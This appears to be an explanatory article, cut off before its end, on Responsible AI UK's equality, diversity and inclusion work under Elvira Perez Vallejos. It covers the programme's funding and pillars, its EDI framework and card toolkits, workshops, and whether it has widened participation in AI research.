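# Elvira Perez Vallejos and equality, diversity and inclusion at Responsible AI UK

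## What is Responsible AI UK, and what is Elvira Perez Vallejos's role in it?

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a British research programme on how to develop and use artificial intelligence so that it benefits people widely without harming or unfairly disadvantaging some of them. It does some of this research itself and pays other groups to do more, using money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. The University of Southampton leads the programme's consortium, which has member universities in all four UK nations. Elvira Perez Vallejos, Professor of Mental Health and Digital Technology at the University of Nottingham, chairs the Equities Pillar, the programme's group responsible for equality, diversity and inclusion.

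### Money and dates

The programme began on 1 May 2023, according to the timeline in *Vision to Reality*, RAi UK's annual report for 2023–24. The University of Southampton announced it publicly on 14 June in *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023), which put the award at £31 million. It named Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, as principal investigator, the person who answers to the funder for a grant. The award was the largest item in a £54 million package. The rest went to net zero projects, two research fellowships and feasibility studies in businesses, according to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*.

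RAi UK's later annual report gives a different total for the UKRI investment, £35 million, and the programme has used that figure since. The difference is probably the further £4 million that UKRI had committed to the £31 million programme. This appears in two nearly identical announcements from May 2024, the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024) and UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, though neither gives the combined figure. The extra money was for the Keystone Projects, RAi UK's three largest research awards, and for smaller "satellite" projects. Two of these together received £1.4 million of it, one to study how to bring public views into AI research and policy and the other to study what would give businesses an incentive to adopt responsible AI.

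The sources also differ on how long the programme lasts. UKRI gives four years, which would take it to spring 2027. The *Responsible AI UK* page from King's College London, a member university, gives five. UKRI is the better authority on this because it funds the programme.

### What the programme does

Most of RAi UK's visible activity is grant-making. In its first year it distributed £14.6 million and built a portfolio of 23 research projects involving 28 UK universities. It received more than 370 applications across its funding schemes. The portfolio consisted of the three Keystone Projects, two satellites, seven "impact accelerators" meant to turn existing research into something people can use, and eleven partnerships with research organisations abroad.

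The programme has since added other kinds of funding. Cornerstone projects let its own postdoctoral researchers lead studies, and Enterprise Fellowships help university researchers turn their work into products or companies. RAi UK also offers short-term collaboration grants in four areas: AI engineering, skills, sustainability, and the deployment of AI, including its costs and benefits.

RAi UK funds teaching materials as well as research. Its skills team first searched for existing courses on responsible AI and found 250 resources. Many listed "responsible AI" as a keyword but taught only technical topics. In September 2024, six projects began developing better material for groups including school pupils and young refugees.

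The policy work consists largely of giving evidence and responding to consultations. Members of the team spoke to House of Lords inquiries on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and on AI in weapons. In October 2025, Sarah Kiden, a Southampton researcher, gave oral evidence on AI regulation to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (RAi UK, 2025).

This work is divided among five "pillars". The chairs listed below are from the first annual report, which names only a deputy for the last pillar.

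| Pillar | Main work | Chair in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and Innovation | Funding calls; coordination of projects | Joel Fischer, Nottingham |
| Skills | Training and teaching materials | Muffy Calder, Glasgow |
| Public Engagement, Outreach and Policy | Events, public debate, advice to policymakers | Sana Khareghani, King's College London |
| Equities | Equality, diversity and inclusion; responsible research; trusted research | Elvira Perez Vallejos, Nottingham |
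| Ecosystem Coordination | Links with other AI research programmes | Jack Stilgoe, University College London (deputy) |

Ramchurn is chief executive. An Executive Management Team sets the strategy across the pillars, under the chairmanship of Tom Rodden, a Nottingham computer scientist.

Unlike the other pillars, the Equities Pillar deals with how the rest of the programme works. It oversees the programme's strategy and statistics on equality, diversity and inclusion, its strategy for responsible research, and "trusted research", the British term for protecting international collaborations from theft, interference and misuse. The University of Southampton's *AI UK*, a project summary written as a plan in the future tense, lists the same three items as "fundamental principles". The pillar's remit therefore matches commitments the consortium made about the whole programme, and does not look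 like a later addition.

### Equality, equity and responsible research

British universities commonly use the term equality, diversity and inclusion (EDI) for three related aims. Equality means fair treatment, diversity means a mix of people and backgrounds, and inclusion means conditions in which all of them can contribute. A research team can be diverse without being inclusive if nobody listens to some of its members.

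Equity, a fourth idea, gives the pillar its name and means fairness that takes account of unequal starting points. Suppose that RAi UK invites two researchers to a two-day workshop, and one of them looks after a disabled parent. Equal treatment gives both the same invitation, which only one can easily accept. Equitable treatment also helps the carer find or pay for cover, so that both can come. RAi UK offers support at its events to people with caring responsibilities, and it described the distinction between equality and equity as a key focus of an event on gender that it held in London in November 2023.

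Equity is harder to administer than equality because, instead of treating everyone identically, organisers have to decide which disadvantages count and how much help is fair. People who agree on the principle can still disagree about a particular case.

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) concerns the research itself more than the people who do it. Researchers who follow it anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on its aims, engage the people it will affect and act on what they learn. For example, a team planning a chatbot for teenagers with depression would anticipate what happens when a user in crisis writes at three in the morning, and reflect on whether a chatbot is the right answer. It would then discuss the plan with teenagers and clinicians, and change or drop the design if necessary. RAi UK uses a version called AREA-Plus, named after the initials of the four activities,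 which applies them to a project's purpose, people, product and process.

EDI and RRI overlap in engagement, since a team that consults only people like itself will miss problems that others would spot at once. RAi UK gives this as its reason for caring about both, saying that trouble follows when developers train systems on narrow datasets or are too much alike themselves. The annual report does not test whether more varied teams build better systems.

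### Chair of the Equities Pillar

Perez Vallejos's job at RAi UK goes by four titles. The programme's web page *Professor Elvira Perez Vallejos* lists her as "Chair Equities Pillar". The first annual report uses both "Equities Pillar Chair" and "Equities Lead", and Durham University's *Meet the Team* uses "Equities Chair".

RAi UK's *Inclusivity and epistemology in AI* (2024), a post that Perez Vallejos signed with two colleagues that November, lists her at the end as "Chair Ethics Pillar". An ethics chair would have a different role and might, for example, decide whether a study may go ahead. "Ethics" is almost certainly a mistake, because none of the programme's five pillars is an ethics pillar and the same post refers to an "Equities Committee".

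It is less clear whether she is also a co-investigator on the UKRI grant behind RAi UK (reference EP/Y009800/1). A co-investigator is a researcher whom the funder recognises as sharing responsibility for a project with the principal investigator. A pillar chair can also be a co-investigator, since Joel Fischer describes himself as both co-investigator and Research Pillar lead on RAi UK on his University of Nottingham page. Her own RAi UK profile mentions only the chair, and Southampton's project page lists only Southampton staff. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *RAi UK AI Champions Initiative* calls her a co-investigator, but of Horizon, a research institute at Nottingham with its own funding.

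Two colleagues share the pillar's work most directly. Shoaib Ehsan, the deputy chair, is an associate professor of computer science at Southampton who works on how mobile robots use cameras to locate themselves and map their surroundings. Virginia Portillo, a research fellow at Nottingham, is the programme's EDI and RRI coordinator. Her job is to help put both into practice across the programme, and RAi UK's *Dr Virginia Portillo* also describes her as a trainer in these subjects. RAi UK's *RAKE* lists her and Perez Vallejos on the team of an Oxford-led project on responsible innovation, with Perez Vallejos as "RAI UK liaison".

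RAi UK lists eight members of the wider committee, including Rodden, who chairs the Executive Management Team, and Caitlin Bentley and Kate Devlin, the deputy chairs of the skills and public engagement pillars respectively. This gives the Equities Pillar direct contact with the people who run much of the rest of the programme, although the membership list doesn't show how often they follow its advice.

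In July 2026 the list still had Perez Vallejos as chair, Ehsan as deputy and Portillo as coordinator. The clearest recent change among the pillar chairs came in July 2025, when Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University took over the Research Pillar. The 2025 annual report presents the programme a little differently from the first. Its chart of the year's activities has rows for ecosystem engagement, policy, research and skills, but none for equities. Ramchurn still credits the "Equities" work by name in the foreword, so the missing row probably reflects the chart's design rather than the end of the pillar.

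### The work that led to the role

Perez Vallejos came to AI through mental health and research with people whom technology companies seldom consult. An earlier University of Nottingham profile lists her as a senior research fellow at Horizon, with expertise in research ethics, social media analysis and the involvement of children and older adults in research. Her research was participatory, meaning that the people being studied helped shape it. Her work with young people included "youth juries", group discussions that ended in recommendations on digital life.

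MindTech, a Nottingham centre for mental health technology, lists Perez Vallejos's interests as the ethics of digital treatments, including those that use machine learning, data privacy and online consent. A mood-tracking app holds information that its user might not want an employer or a parent to see, and a person in distress may find it hard to study the terms and conditions.

Her most direct preparation was as director for RRI at the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub), an earlier programme on systems, such as robots, that act with some independence. Much of RAi UK's leadership also came from the hub: Ramchurn was its director, Fischer was its research director and Devlin ran its advocacy and engagement. In April 2023, a month before RAi UK began, the hub commissioned a set of projects to carry its work over into the new programme. Perez Vallejos was on the team for one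 that turned the hub's experience of responsible research into guidance. Her job at RAi UK was therefore close to the one she already had, but it now explicitly included EDI.

She has continued her own research while holding the chair. In the University of Nottingham interview *Prof. Elvira Perez Vallejos wins AI Ethics award*, she said she was currently studying AI in end-of-life care and bereavement, including "griefbots", programs that imitate a dead person in conversation. She thinks they might comfort some mourners and hinder the grieving of others, and she wants ethical guidelines that cover consent, privacy and the effects on the bereaved.

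In June 2024 RAi UK gave Perez Vallejos a second position as one of its first AI Champions, a network of clinicians and researchers who promote the responsible use of AI in the National Health Service (NHS) and social care. The scheme belongs to the Health and Social Care Working Group, which the surgeon Prokar Dasgupta leads, and not to the Equities Pillar. Ramchurn's talk slides, *Responsible Ai UK* (2025), list what champions can do within their organisations: train colleagues, check that projects meet national policies and ethical standards, work with patients and carers, and monitor whether AI affects outcomes fairly. When she was appointed, Perez Vallejos told Horizon Digital Economy Research that AI "isn't a replacement for human care" but could make care more personal and better integrated.

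In February 2025, the organisation Women in AI Ethics included her in its annual list of "One Hundred Brilliant Women in AI Ethics". The University of Nottingham's *Prof Elvira Perez Vallejos named 2025's One of One Hundred Brilliant Women* (2025) attributes her inclusion to her contributions to the discussion of AI and its effects on everyday life, and does not mention the Equities Pillar.

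## What does leading equality, diversity and inclusion for the programme involve?

The Equities Pillar's main document is the EDI Framework, which sets out RAi UK's aims on equality, diversity and inclusion and what it will do to reach them. The pillar owns the framework and is responsible for revising it. RAi UK published it in its own name with no listed author, so Perez Vallejos answers for the commitments as chair but may not have written them. Some of the wording probably predates the programme. One passage is about finding future researchers in "all specialisms linked to autonomous systems", which was the TAS Hub's subject and is an odd description of responsible AI.

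The pillar has to work mostly by persuasion because universities employ the researchers, set their hours and decide whom to promote. RAi UK concedes in the framework that its influence is limited. It divides its commitments into what it "aims" to do and what it "will" do, and some of the "will" commitments are still not very firm.

### The four objectives

The framework's first objective is a healthy research culture. RAi UK believes people assume that their colleagues all have the same availability, and so ask for work at short notice from someone who is ill or looking after a relative. It promises a system for colleagues to signal when they are available, and says requests will make clear how much work they involve. It will also "advocate" minimum notice periods rather than require them.

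The second objective is to create diverse research teams, and RAi UK says it will measure the diversity of teams while respecting people's privacy. This is difficult in a small team. If a group of six reports that it has one disabled member, colleagues may well know who it is. RAi UK also promises a code of conduct, a clear process for raising concerns, and action when colleagues withdraw from the programme. Acting on withdrawals is a good idea because people who have left seldom fill in surveys about why.

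The third objective is to build EDI into the design of research. RAi UK will use "tailored Equality Impact Assessments", which check how a plan would affect different groups of people, and will give participants the results of studies in an accessible form. It aims to pay participants fairly for their time but doesn't commit to doing so. The framework requires the team to explain its choice of sample, but not every sample has to be diverse. For example, a study of how women over 70 use voice assistants doesn't need to include young men.

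The fourth objective is communication. RAi UK promises a coordinator, EDI ambassadors and an EDI contact in each project. The contacts matter because a small committee can't follow more than 20 projects closely. RAi UK also aims to share realistic targets and reflect openly on its "EDI successes and failures".

### The two card decks

It is hard to know what commitments like these mean for a particular project. RAi UK's main tools for working this out are two decks of cards, both free online and developed largely at Nottingham.

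The Responsible Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards, or RI Cards, turn AREA-Plus into a deck of cards that a team can use to plan a project or look back on one. According to Cardographer, a University of Nottingham website for card decks, the deck has 16 main cards, one for each AREA-Plus pairing, such as "anticipate" with "people". The top half of each card has questions to discuss (the "prompts"), and the bottom half has actions that might help (the "practice").

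Perez Vallejos was one of at least nine people involved in making a deck of cards on responsible innovation, according to Cardographer's *Responsible Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards*. Portillo, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2023) introduced the deck in *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) Prompts and Practice Cards* and were already preparing a second version in response to users' comments.

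Representatives of all three Keystone Projects said they had used the RI Cards to prepare their proposals, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Responsible Innovation Prompt and Practice cards TAS final report* (2024). The BBC used the cards to develop its own toolkit. Horizon helped create the cards, so it is reporting on its own product. A team can also use the cards without changing its proposal much.

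Cardographer's *Equality, Diversity and Inclusion (EDI) Cards* starts from three questions: how inclusive is my work, whom does it include or exclude, and how does EDI relate to me? It lists six authors, who do not include Perez Vallejos. Each card has a picture, a short explanation of an issue and some open questions. The cards cover definitions, features of people and situations that can lead to exclusion, possible remedies, and complications. A few deal with digital manufacturing, the field of a research network that helped fund the deck.

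Cardographer recommends two ways to play. In "Random Draw", a group discusses one card, draws another from a different theme and discusses how the two combine. For example, a group that draws a card on age and then one on measures of success might have to work out how it would know whether older people felt welcome. In "EDI by Design", the group picks cards that fit its own project, identifies what is good and bad about the project for inclusion, and then looks for practical obstacles to improving it.

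### An hour with AREA-Plus

Teams still writing a proposal can use a shorter exercise from RAi UK's *RRI Toolkit*. It comes early because many of the important decisions are fixed by the time a project is funded. The exercise takes about an hour, with 35 to 55 minutes for four discussions and the rest for deciding what to do.

In an invented example, a university team and a software company want to build an AI speech system that answers the phone at doctors' surgeries and books appointments. Their draft plan is to train it on recordings from one surgery, recruit 60 volunteers by email to test it, and judge it by how many calls it handles without a receptionist.

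The team first spends 5 to 10 minutes discussing the purpose of the research. They use the toolkit's questions to consider why anyone should do it and whether it is controversial or disruptive. They say it is needed because patients wait too long on the phone. But a system could score well on their chosen measure by annoying callers until they hang up, so the team changes the main measure to the share of callers who get a suitable appointment and counts abandoned calls as failures.

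The team spends the next 10 to 15 minutes discussing who benefits, who might suffer, who is indirectly affected, and whether the right people are involved. Callers with clear speech and common accents would gain most, while those with a stammer, or with slurred speech after a stroke, might not be able to book at all. Receptionists would have to take all the calls the system couldn't handle. An email invitation would miss many callers with speech difficulties, so the team decides to recruit testers in waiting rooms and through a stroke charity, and to pay them. It will collect recordings from several surgeries and report errors separately for different groups of callers, because a good overall average can hide terrible results for a few callers.

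The team also spends 10 to 15 minutes on Product, which covers possible uses, unintended consequences and environmental effects. The company might reuse recordings of callers describing their symptoms to train other products, or a surgery might start letting the system decide whose problem is urgent, which nobody has tested. The team adds a ban on reuse to the contract and sets a date for deleting the recordings. The system will put any caller who mentions an emergency, such as chest pain, straight through to a person. The team will also check whether a smaller model that uses less electricity works as well.

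The last discussion, another 10 to 15 minutes, covers process, including research ethics and how the team will make time to rethink its plans. A person ringing up with a high fever is too ill to consent to a study, so the first trial will use made-up bookings. The team also schedules a review in month four, when testers and receptionists can still change the design.

Finally, the team acts by writing its decisions into an "RRI Action Plan", which RAi UK says should commit time and resources to specific activities. For example, "Involve diverse users" would be too vague, but the plan could say that the research fellow will run sessions in months two and three with 60 patients, who will each receive £50 from a budget of £3,000.

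The exercise costs little, though it may lead to expensive changes. Its results depend on who takes part. A team in which nobody has thought about stammering could finish the discussion of people in ten minutes and leave the plan unchanged. RAi UK recommends including stakeholders in the exercise or repeating it with them. In this example, a second session with stakeholders would probably be more useful than the first.

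### What researchers found when they tried it

On 2 May 2024 the pillar brought representatives of RAi UK's funded projects to Nottingham to discuss how to apply EDI and RRI. They shared their experiences and spent the afternoon in small groups with both card decks, comparing their projects' strengths and weaknesses and looking for ways to deal with risks. RAi UK called the day "inspiring and thought-provoking" but reported no specific findings. Few could be expected, since the Keystone Projects had begun only the day before.

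More detail came from the seven Impact Accelerator projects, which the pillar asked to write 200 to 300 words each about their practice between November 2024 and April 2025. Portillo reviewed the responses in *Reflecting on RAi UK Impact Accelerator project’s Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI)*, which Perez Vallejos approved as chair. All seven projects had considered EDI or RRI, but in quite different ways. A project on AI in policing had made its tools accessible to colour-blind users. Another, on building equality into AI standards, had found the principles easier to apply to the outside world than to its own team. Projects struggled with part-time staff, members in different places and a lack of regular time for these discussions. Teams are less likely to admit to their funder that they did very little, so the standards project's frank account is more informative than the general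 agreement that EDI is valuable.

The pillar's second workshop was part of a programme-wide meeting in Manchester on 18 and 19 November 2025. Early-career researchers from five Cornerstone and three Keystone projects gave short talks on what they had tried, what had gone wrong and what they had done about it. Everyone then discussed this in small groups, with RI Cards to use and take home. RAi UK's *RRI and EDI into practice*, credited to Portillo, her Nottingham colleague Peter Craigon and Perez Vallejos, reports that most teams had trouble working with people outside the project, particularly in recruiting participants and collaborating with partners. Members of teams that mixed disciplines also had trouble understanding one another, possibly because of unspoken assumptions.

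Participants, who were at the start of their careers, felt that the work of dealing with all this was "often invisible and unrecognised", and they wanted more credit for it. This is a serious complaint, because researchers who spend weeks earning a community group's trust have less time to write the papers they need to get their next job.

The pillar replied that it saw the difficulties as opportunities to learn from experience and from peers, not as "indicators of failure". That is reasonable as encouragement, since it is harder for a team to recruit people who distrust researchers than to recruit its own students. But the reply leaves open how anyone would recognise a real failure. If a project never recruits the people it set out to include, its findings will leave them out, however much the researchers learned. RAi UK has a guiding principle, "Fail better — responsibly", that commits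 it to improving quickly when it gets something wrong, which requires it to sometimes acknowledge that it has failed.

The reply also leaves open who will give the researchers credit. The pillar recommends strong EDI and RRI leadership within each project, which would make responsibilities clearer but could also leave one junior person with more of the same unrewarded work. RAi UK's RRI Toolkit more specifically recommends that projects set aside time and money for this work and that universities value it in promotion. RAi UK can build the time and money into its grants, but it can only argue for universities to change how they promote people.

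### RAKE

Perez Vallejos has also worked to get these methods used outside RAi UK. RAKE (Responsible Innovation Advantage in Knowledge Exchange) was an Impact Accelerator project that ran from December 2023 to November 2025 under Marina Jirotka at Oxford. It aimed to find out how companies and other organisations could make responsible innovation part of their normal work.

At the start, the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham academics receive funding to help make Artificial Intelligence safe to use* (2023) announced that Perez Vallejos, Portillo and Carolyn Ten Holter of Oxford would lead one strand of the work. They were to map current practice, look for gaps and develop guidance. They would work with UKRI's doctoral training centres, new AI companies and the standards association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which writes technical standards.

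The best-documented part of RAKE is a trial at Kainos, a digital services company with nearly 3,000 employees. Over four months, the researchers surveyed delivery managers, who oversee software projects for clients, and gave them introductory workshops. The managers then used the RI Cards in their ordinary work for eight weeks, reported back weekly and answered a second survey. Kainos later held its own workshops on fitting the cards into Agile development, a way of building software in short cycles with frequent changes. RAi UK (2025) says the findings helped Kainos prototype a tool to guide managers through responsible innovation. RAi UK also lists its white paper, *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), among the project's results.

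RAi UK goes further and says that RAKE "proves that responsible innovation enhances rather than hinders commercial development". A trial in one company can't prove this. Kainos's senior managers already favoured responsible innovation, and RAi UK reports no comparison with teams that didn't use the cards and no figures on cost, speed or quality. Three of RAKE's six team members, including Perez Vallejos, had helped to make the cards. The trial does show that commercial teams can fit the cards into a working week.

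The results of the strand that Perez Vallejos was to help lead are less clear. RAi UK confirms that RAKE worked with doctoral centres and an international standards organisation, but nearly all the achievements it describes are from Kainos. RAi UK also does not explain what she did as the programme's liaison.

### Which commitments has RAi UK carried out?

The framework leaves the details of its actions and measures of success to a separate Implementation Plan, which RAi UK does not appear to have published. Its *EDI Toolkit* has nearly the same sentence about guiding leaders and teams as the framework, but without the words "and Implementation Plan". Neither page has a date, so RAi UK may have dropped the plan, kept it internal, or just shortened the sentence.

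Without the plan, the public evidence on individual commitments is uneven.

| Commitment | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Appoint an EDI and RRI coordinator | Done; Portillo holds the post |
| Hold events and share guidance | Done; two workshops, online toolkits and project blogs |
| Name an EDI contact in each project | Unclear; in 2025 Portillo was still recommending a lead for each project |
| Develop a code of conduct | RAi UK says it has one, but the text does not appear to be public |
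| Survey colleagues regularly | RAi UK planned a survey for autumn 2024; its 2025 annual report has no results |
| Measure the diversity of teams | No figures in the first annual report's Equities chapter or in the 2025 report |
| Advocate minimum notice for work requests | No mention in either place |
| Use tailored equality impact assessments | No mention in either place |

RAi UK has done best on the commitments that produce an event, a web page or a job title. There is little public evidence that it has kept those that would change people's working weeks. It could be applying a rule about notice periods, for example, through internal emails, but it did say it aimed to share its targets openly.

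The code of conduct covers events, members' meetings, exchanges among committees, and publications and social media. The toolkit page omits what matters most to someone with a complaint, which is whom to tell and what happens next. The Research Culture Survey would have been the most direct test of the framework's first objective. It was meant to involve the wider community in "setting expectations and encouraging change", so the results would matter to respondents as well as to outsiders.

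RAi UK did carry out a narrower survey after people raised concerns about its "sandpits", residential workshops of three to five days at which 20 to 30 researchers from different fields devise new projects together. RAi UK chose the format to help early-career researchers start their own projects, and 27 people attended the first sandpit, near Chesham in June 2024. RAi UK's *Research sandpits* does not specify the concerns, but a parent who can't be away overnight would struggle to attend a residential workshop. In spring 2025 RAi UK surveyed past participants and held a focus group, aiming to recommend anything from small adjustments to a different format. Its 2025 annual report described the review as still in progress.

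## Has the programme widened who takes part in AI research and public debate?

RAi UK has given money and a platform to some people who seldom get either in AI, such as asylum seekers and gig workers. It has published much less about who applies for its grants or comes to its events, so it is hard to tell how far it has changed who takes part overall. The number of events is a poor guide, because an event can attract the usual people, and newcomers can attend without anyone acting on what they say.

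### Funding calls and review panels

RAi UK has the most control over who does research when it decides whom to fund. Its largest competition was for the Keystone Projects, at £2 million to £3.5 million each. In the full text of the call, *Keystone Projects* (2023), RAi UK said it wanted to "extend and enhance the diversity of the network of researchers". It therefore let each applicant join only one proposal, allowed each institution to lead only one full proposal, and barred its own investigators from leading any. UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects* has the same conditions, so they were part of the funder's official terms. These rules stop a few well-connected people from joining many bids and spread money across people and institutions, but not necessarily across genders or ethnic groups.

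RAi UK also welcomed applicants who worked part-time, shared a job or needed flexible hours, but its timetable was tight. It gave advance notice of the call on 1 November 2023, published it in full on 30 November and wanted expressions of interest by 15 December. Teams that got through had from 8 January to 16 February to write a proposal for up to £3.5 million, although they could take another month over the detailed budget. A professor with an established group and a research manager can meet these deadlines much more easily than a part-time lecturer with small children. Project leaders also generally had to be lecturers or above, and holders of postdoctoral fellowships could not lead.

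Reviewers judged proposals mainly on their quality and fit with RAi UK's vision. A single "secondary" criterion, one of several, covered both plans to embed responsible innovation and "adequate consideration of EDI" in the research. RAi UK also said it would not fund proposals that failed to build EDI and RRI into their topic and working practices. EDI was therefore closer to a minimum standard than a way to make up for a mediocre proposal.

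A panel of RAi UK leaders and independent members first sifted the expressions of interest. Experts then reviewed the full proposals, and a second panel, with members from RAi UK, UKRI and elsewhere, chose the winners. RAi UK says it considers background, discipline, gender and seniority when forming review panels, but gives no figures for their membership. The Research and Innovation Pillar ran the competitions, so the Equities Pillar's influence on the awards was indirect.

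### Who got the money?

RAi UK chose its 23 first-year projects from more than 370 applications, or about one in sixteen. The projects involved 28 UK universities and more than 150 partner organisations outside academia. The call for international partnerships alone drew 78 proposals for eleven awards. These proposals were led by more than 40 universities and other organisations across all four UK nations.

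These figures show that the money didn't all go to a few universities, but not whether it went to new people, since all 28 universities could have put forward researchers who already had plenty of grants. RAi UK has analysed its projects by discipline and found a good mix of computer scientists, social scientists, medical researchers and people in the arts and humanities. To judge whether it has widened participation in other ways, one would need to compare the gender, ethnicity and disability status of its applicants and winners with those in similar programmes.

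RAi UK promised to measure the diversity of teams, and it has collected at least some data of this kind. RAi UK (2025) describes a sandpit for British and Indian researchers in September 2024, where it asked participants to fill in a voluntary, anonymous EDI survey to help it find gaps. However, it tends to publish other sorts of data. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) breaks down attendance at the first UK AI Research Symposium by job, but not by gender or ethnicity. RAi UK organised the symposium with two other UKRI-funded groups in September 2025, and it brought together 340 researchers from 59 institutions. Postdoctoral researchers made up 32% of attendees, students 18% and full professors 7%, so junior researchers were well represented.

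In January 2026, RAi UK announced its most recent awards, eleven short projects costing just under £200,000 in total (*RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants to support the UK’s Mission*, 2026). In one of them, Miriam Fernandez of the Open University is studying how AI affects the gender pay gap, so RAi UK clearly still funds work on equality. But the announcement again doesn't include the number of applicants or any information about their backgrounds.

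### Three awards to women

Women lead all three Keystone Projects, each of which received about £3.5 million, according to UKRI. Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads PROBabLE Futures, which studies how police and courts should treat uncertain results from AI systems. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London leads AdSoLve, which is about the limitations of large language models in medicine and law. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow leads PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), which is developing ways for people without a technical background to check AI systems for harm.

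Perez Vallejos celebrated this in a signed statement in the first annual report. She wrote that gender "wasn't directly a factor" in the selection, but that RAi UK's commitment to EDI had "manifested in a diverse applicant pool". In the RAi UK post that she signed with Kate Devlin and Caitlin Bentley, the three also say that gender was not a factor. They add that RAi UK's diverse leadership, its representative Equities Committee and its use of EDI values as a selection criterion "contributed to the fact that qualified and ambitious women applied".

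The competition's EDI criterion applied to research plans, so gender could play no part in the judging even though EDI was assessed. Reviewers could mark a team down for ignoring disabled users without considering its leader's gender, and an all-male team with a good plan could have passed. The authors claim that RAi UK's practices encouraged women to apply, which is compatible with reviewers ignoring gender.

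The claim is plausible, since a part-time professor might well decide to bid after reading that RAi UK welcomes part-time applicants. The best evidence would be the share of women among applicants, compared with the share in similar competitions that made less effort. The annual report's chapters on research and equities do not give that share, and Perez Vallejos does not quantify the "diverse applicant pool".

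The winners can't fill the gap because there are only three of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that women led half of the proposals and that every proposal had the same chance of success. The probability of women winning all three awards would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is one in eight. If women led only 30% of the proposals, it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, which is about one in 37. The result is unremarkable under the first assumption and surprising under the second, and nobody can choose between them without the real share. (Three awards to men would not have shown much either. With 30% of proposals from women, that would happen 34% of the time.)

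The leaders of the two satellite projects, Helen Kennedy and Diane Coyle, are also women. Even if women had led half of the proposals, all five projects would have had women leaders by chance only about 3% of the time. However, men led several of the other 18 projects in the first-year portfolio, such as Nick Bryan-Kinns's work on bias in AI music generation, so the result depends heavily on which awards one counts. A much better test would count the women leading all 23 projects and those among the unsuccessful applicants.

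Even if the result were clearly not due to chance, its cause would still be uncertain. Responsible AI draws on law and the social sciences as well as computer science, and may attract more women than AI research in general. Oswald, Liakata and Stumpf might also have applied to any funder offering £3.5 million for this work. RAi UK could fairly easily ask them, and the women who applied unsuccessfully, whether anything in the call affected their decision to apply.

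### From town halls to a hackathon

Public engagement was mainly the job of a different pillar, under Sana Khareghani, while Jack Stilgoe led a working group on public dialogue. The Equities Pillar contributed largely by making events easier to attend and speak at. It considered accessibility when choosing venues and promised experienced facilitators and "EDI Allies", people on hand to help anyone who needed it.

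RAi UK began by asking people what it should fund. Between June and October 2023 it held open town halls in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff, and it reports 22 roundtables in all. RAi UK used these discussions to choose the three themes of the Keystone call: AI in organisations and economies, the harms and benefits of AI, and AI law and regulation.

It is less clear that the programme involved the public much. RAi UK says the town halls were popular with academics eager to hear how the programme would support them, and that it was pleased to see people from outside universities too. The roundtables were for academics, companies, charities and government. A charity director may know a great deal about how AI affects welfare claimants, but is still a professional representing an organisation. RAi UK had counted more than 6,250 attendees at its events by its first annual report, but did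 not say how many were members of the public or how many came more than once.

RAi UK's *Gender Equity in AI* (2023) advertised a two-hour event on 2 November 2023 for "EDI experts, artists, industry innovators and gender advocates". They were to hear short provocations, discuss them in groups and identify concrete actions for RAi UK to support. Four themes came out of the discussions:

- better data ethics and more representative datasets for large language models
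- AI systems that reflect many voices and deal with imbalances of power
- AI that supports different cultures and languages without bias
- wider public understanding of AI

These priorities are reasonable but strikingly general for an event about gender. None concerns hiring, pay, promotion or why women leave the field, and none is a concrete action. RAi UK said the themes could inform its research, and it later funded work on some of them. CulturAI, for example, is a project on how to write instructions for AI systems so that their answers respect different cultures. But CulturAI came out of the June 2024 sandpit, and RAi UK does not trace it to the gender event. Many people in the field were already worried about narrow datasets, so RAi UK might have funded the same work without the event.

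RAi UK also took its message to art festivals, museums and a community talk at the Heart Centre in Leeds. This is sensible, since people who would never register for a roundtable at the Royal Society might visit an exhibition. RAi UK doesn't say how many people it reached this way or what it learned from them.

The event for girls in India that Perez Vallejos described in the annual report as an upcoming highlight took place in September 2024 at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi. It was held with Technovation, a charity that teaches girls to build technology. According to RAi UK's *2024 Builders of Better AI* (2024), 60 schoolgirls from across India came and devised ten AI-based solutions to problems such as girls' safety and sustainable farming. Perez Vallejos introduced them to responsible innovation and the RI Cards, and mentors from companies including Google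 helped them develop their ideas. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Supporting 'Builders of Better AI'* confirms that she and her Nottingham colleague Neelima Sailaja took part.

The hackathon reached people outside the usual research community. Perez Vallejos said such events help give young women the confidence they need to join conversations about technology. That may be true, but RAi UK did not report surveying the girls before and after the event, or checking later whether any of them continued with AI. It announced the hackathon as the first event in a collaboration with a Technovation-led alliance that hopes to reach 25 million girls. The next step it publicised was a 45-minute online talk by Technovation's founder that December (*In Conversation with*, 2024).

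### Public Voices in AI

The programme's most thorough attempt to include the public was Public Voices in AI, a £750,000 satellite project that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Helen Kennedy and Ros Williams of the University of Sheffield led the team, which included Stilgoe. Their partners included University College London, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI* does not list Perez Vallejos in its team credits, so the project is evidence about the programme rather than her own work.

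The project had five main parts.

| Part | Whom or what it covered |
|---|---|
| Evidence review | 320 pieces of existing evidence on public views of AI |
| Survey | More than 4,000 AI researchers in different countries |
| Community studies | Minoritised and excluded groups in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth |
| Public Voices in AI Fund | Four community projects, with up to £195,000 between them |
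| People's Advisory Panel | Six members of the public |

Susan Oman carried out the evidence review with Sara Cannizzaro and summarised it in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*. They found that researchers who are positive about AI tend to report that the public is too, while critics tend to report that the public is worried. Few studies properly included a diverse population, and some collected demographic data but never used it to check whether groups disagreed.

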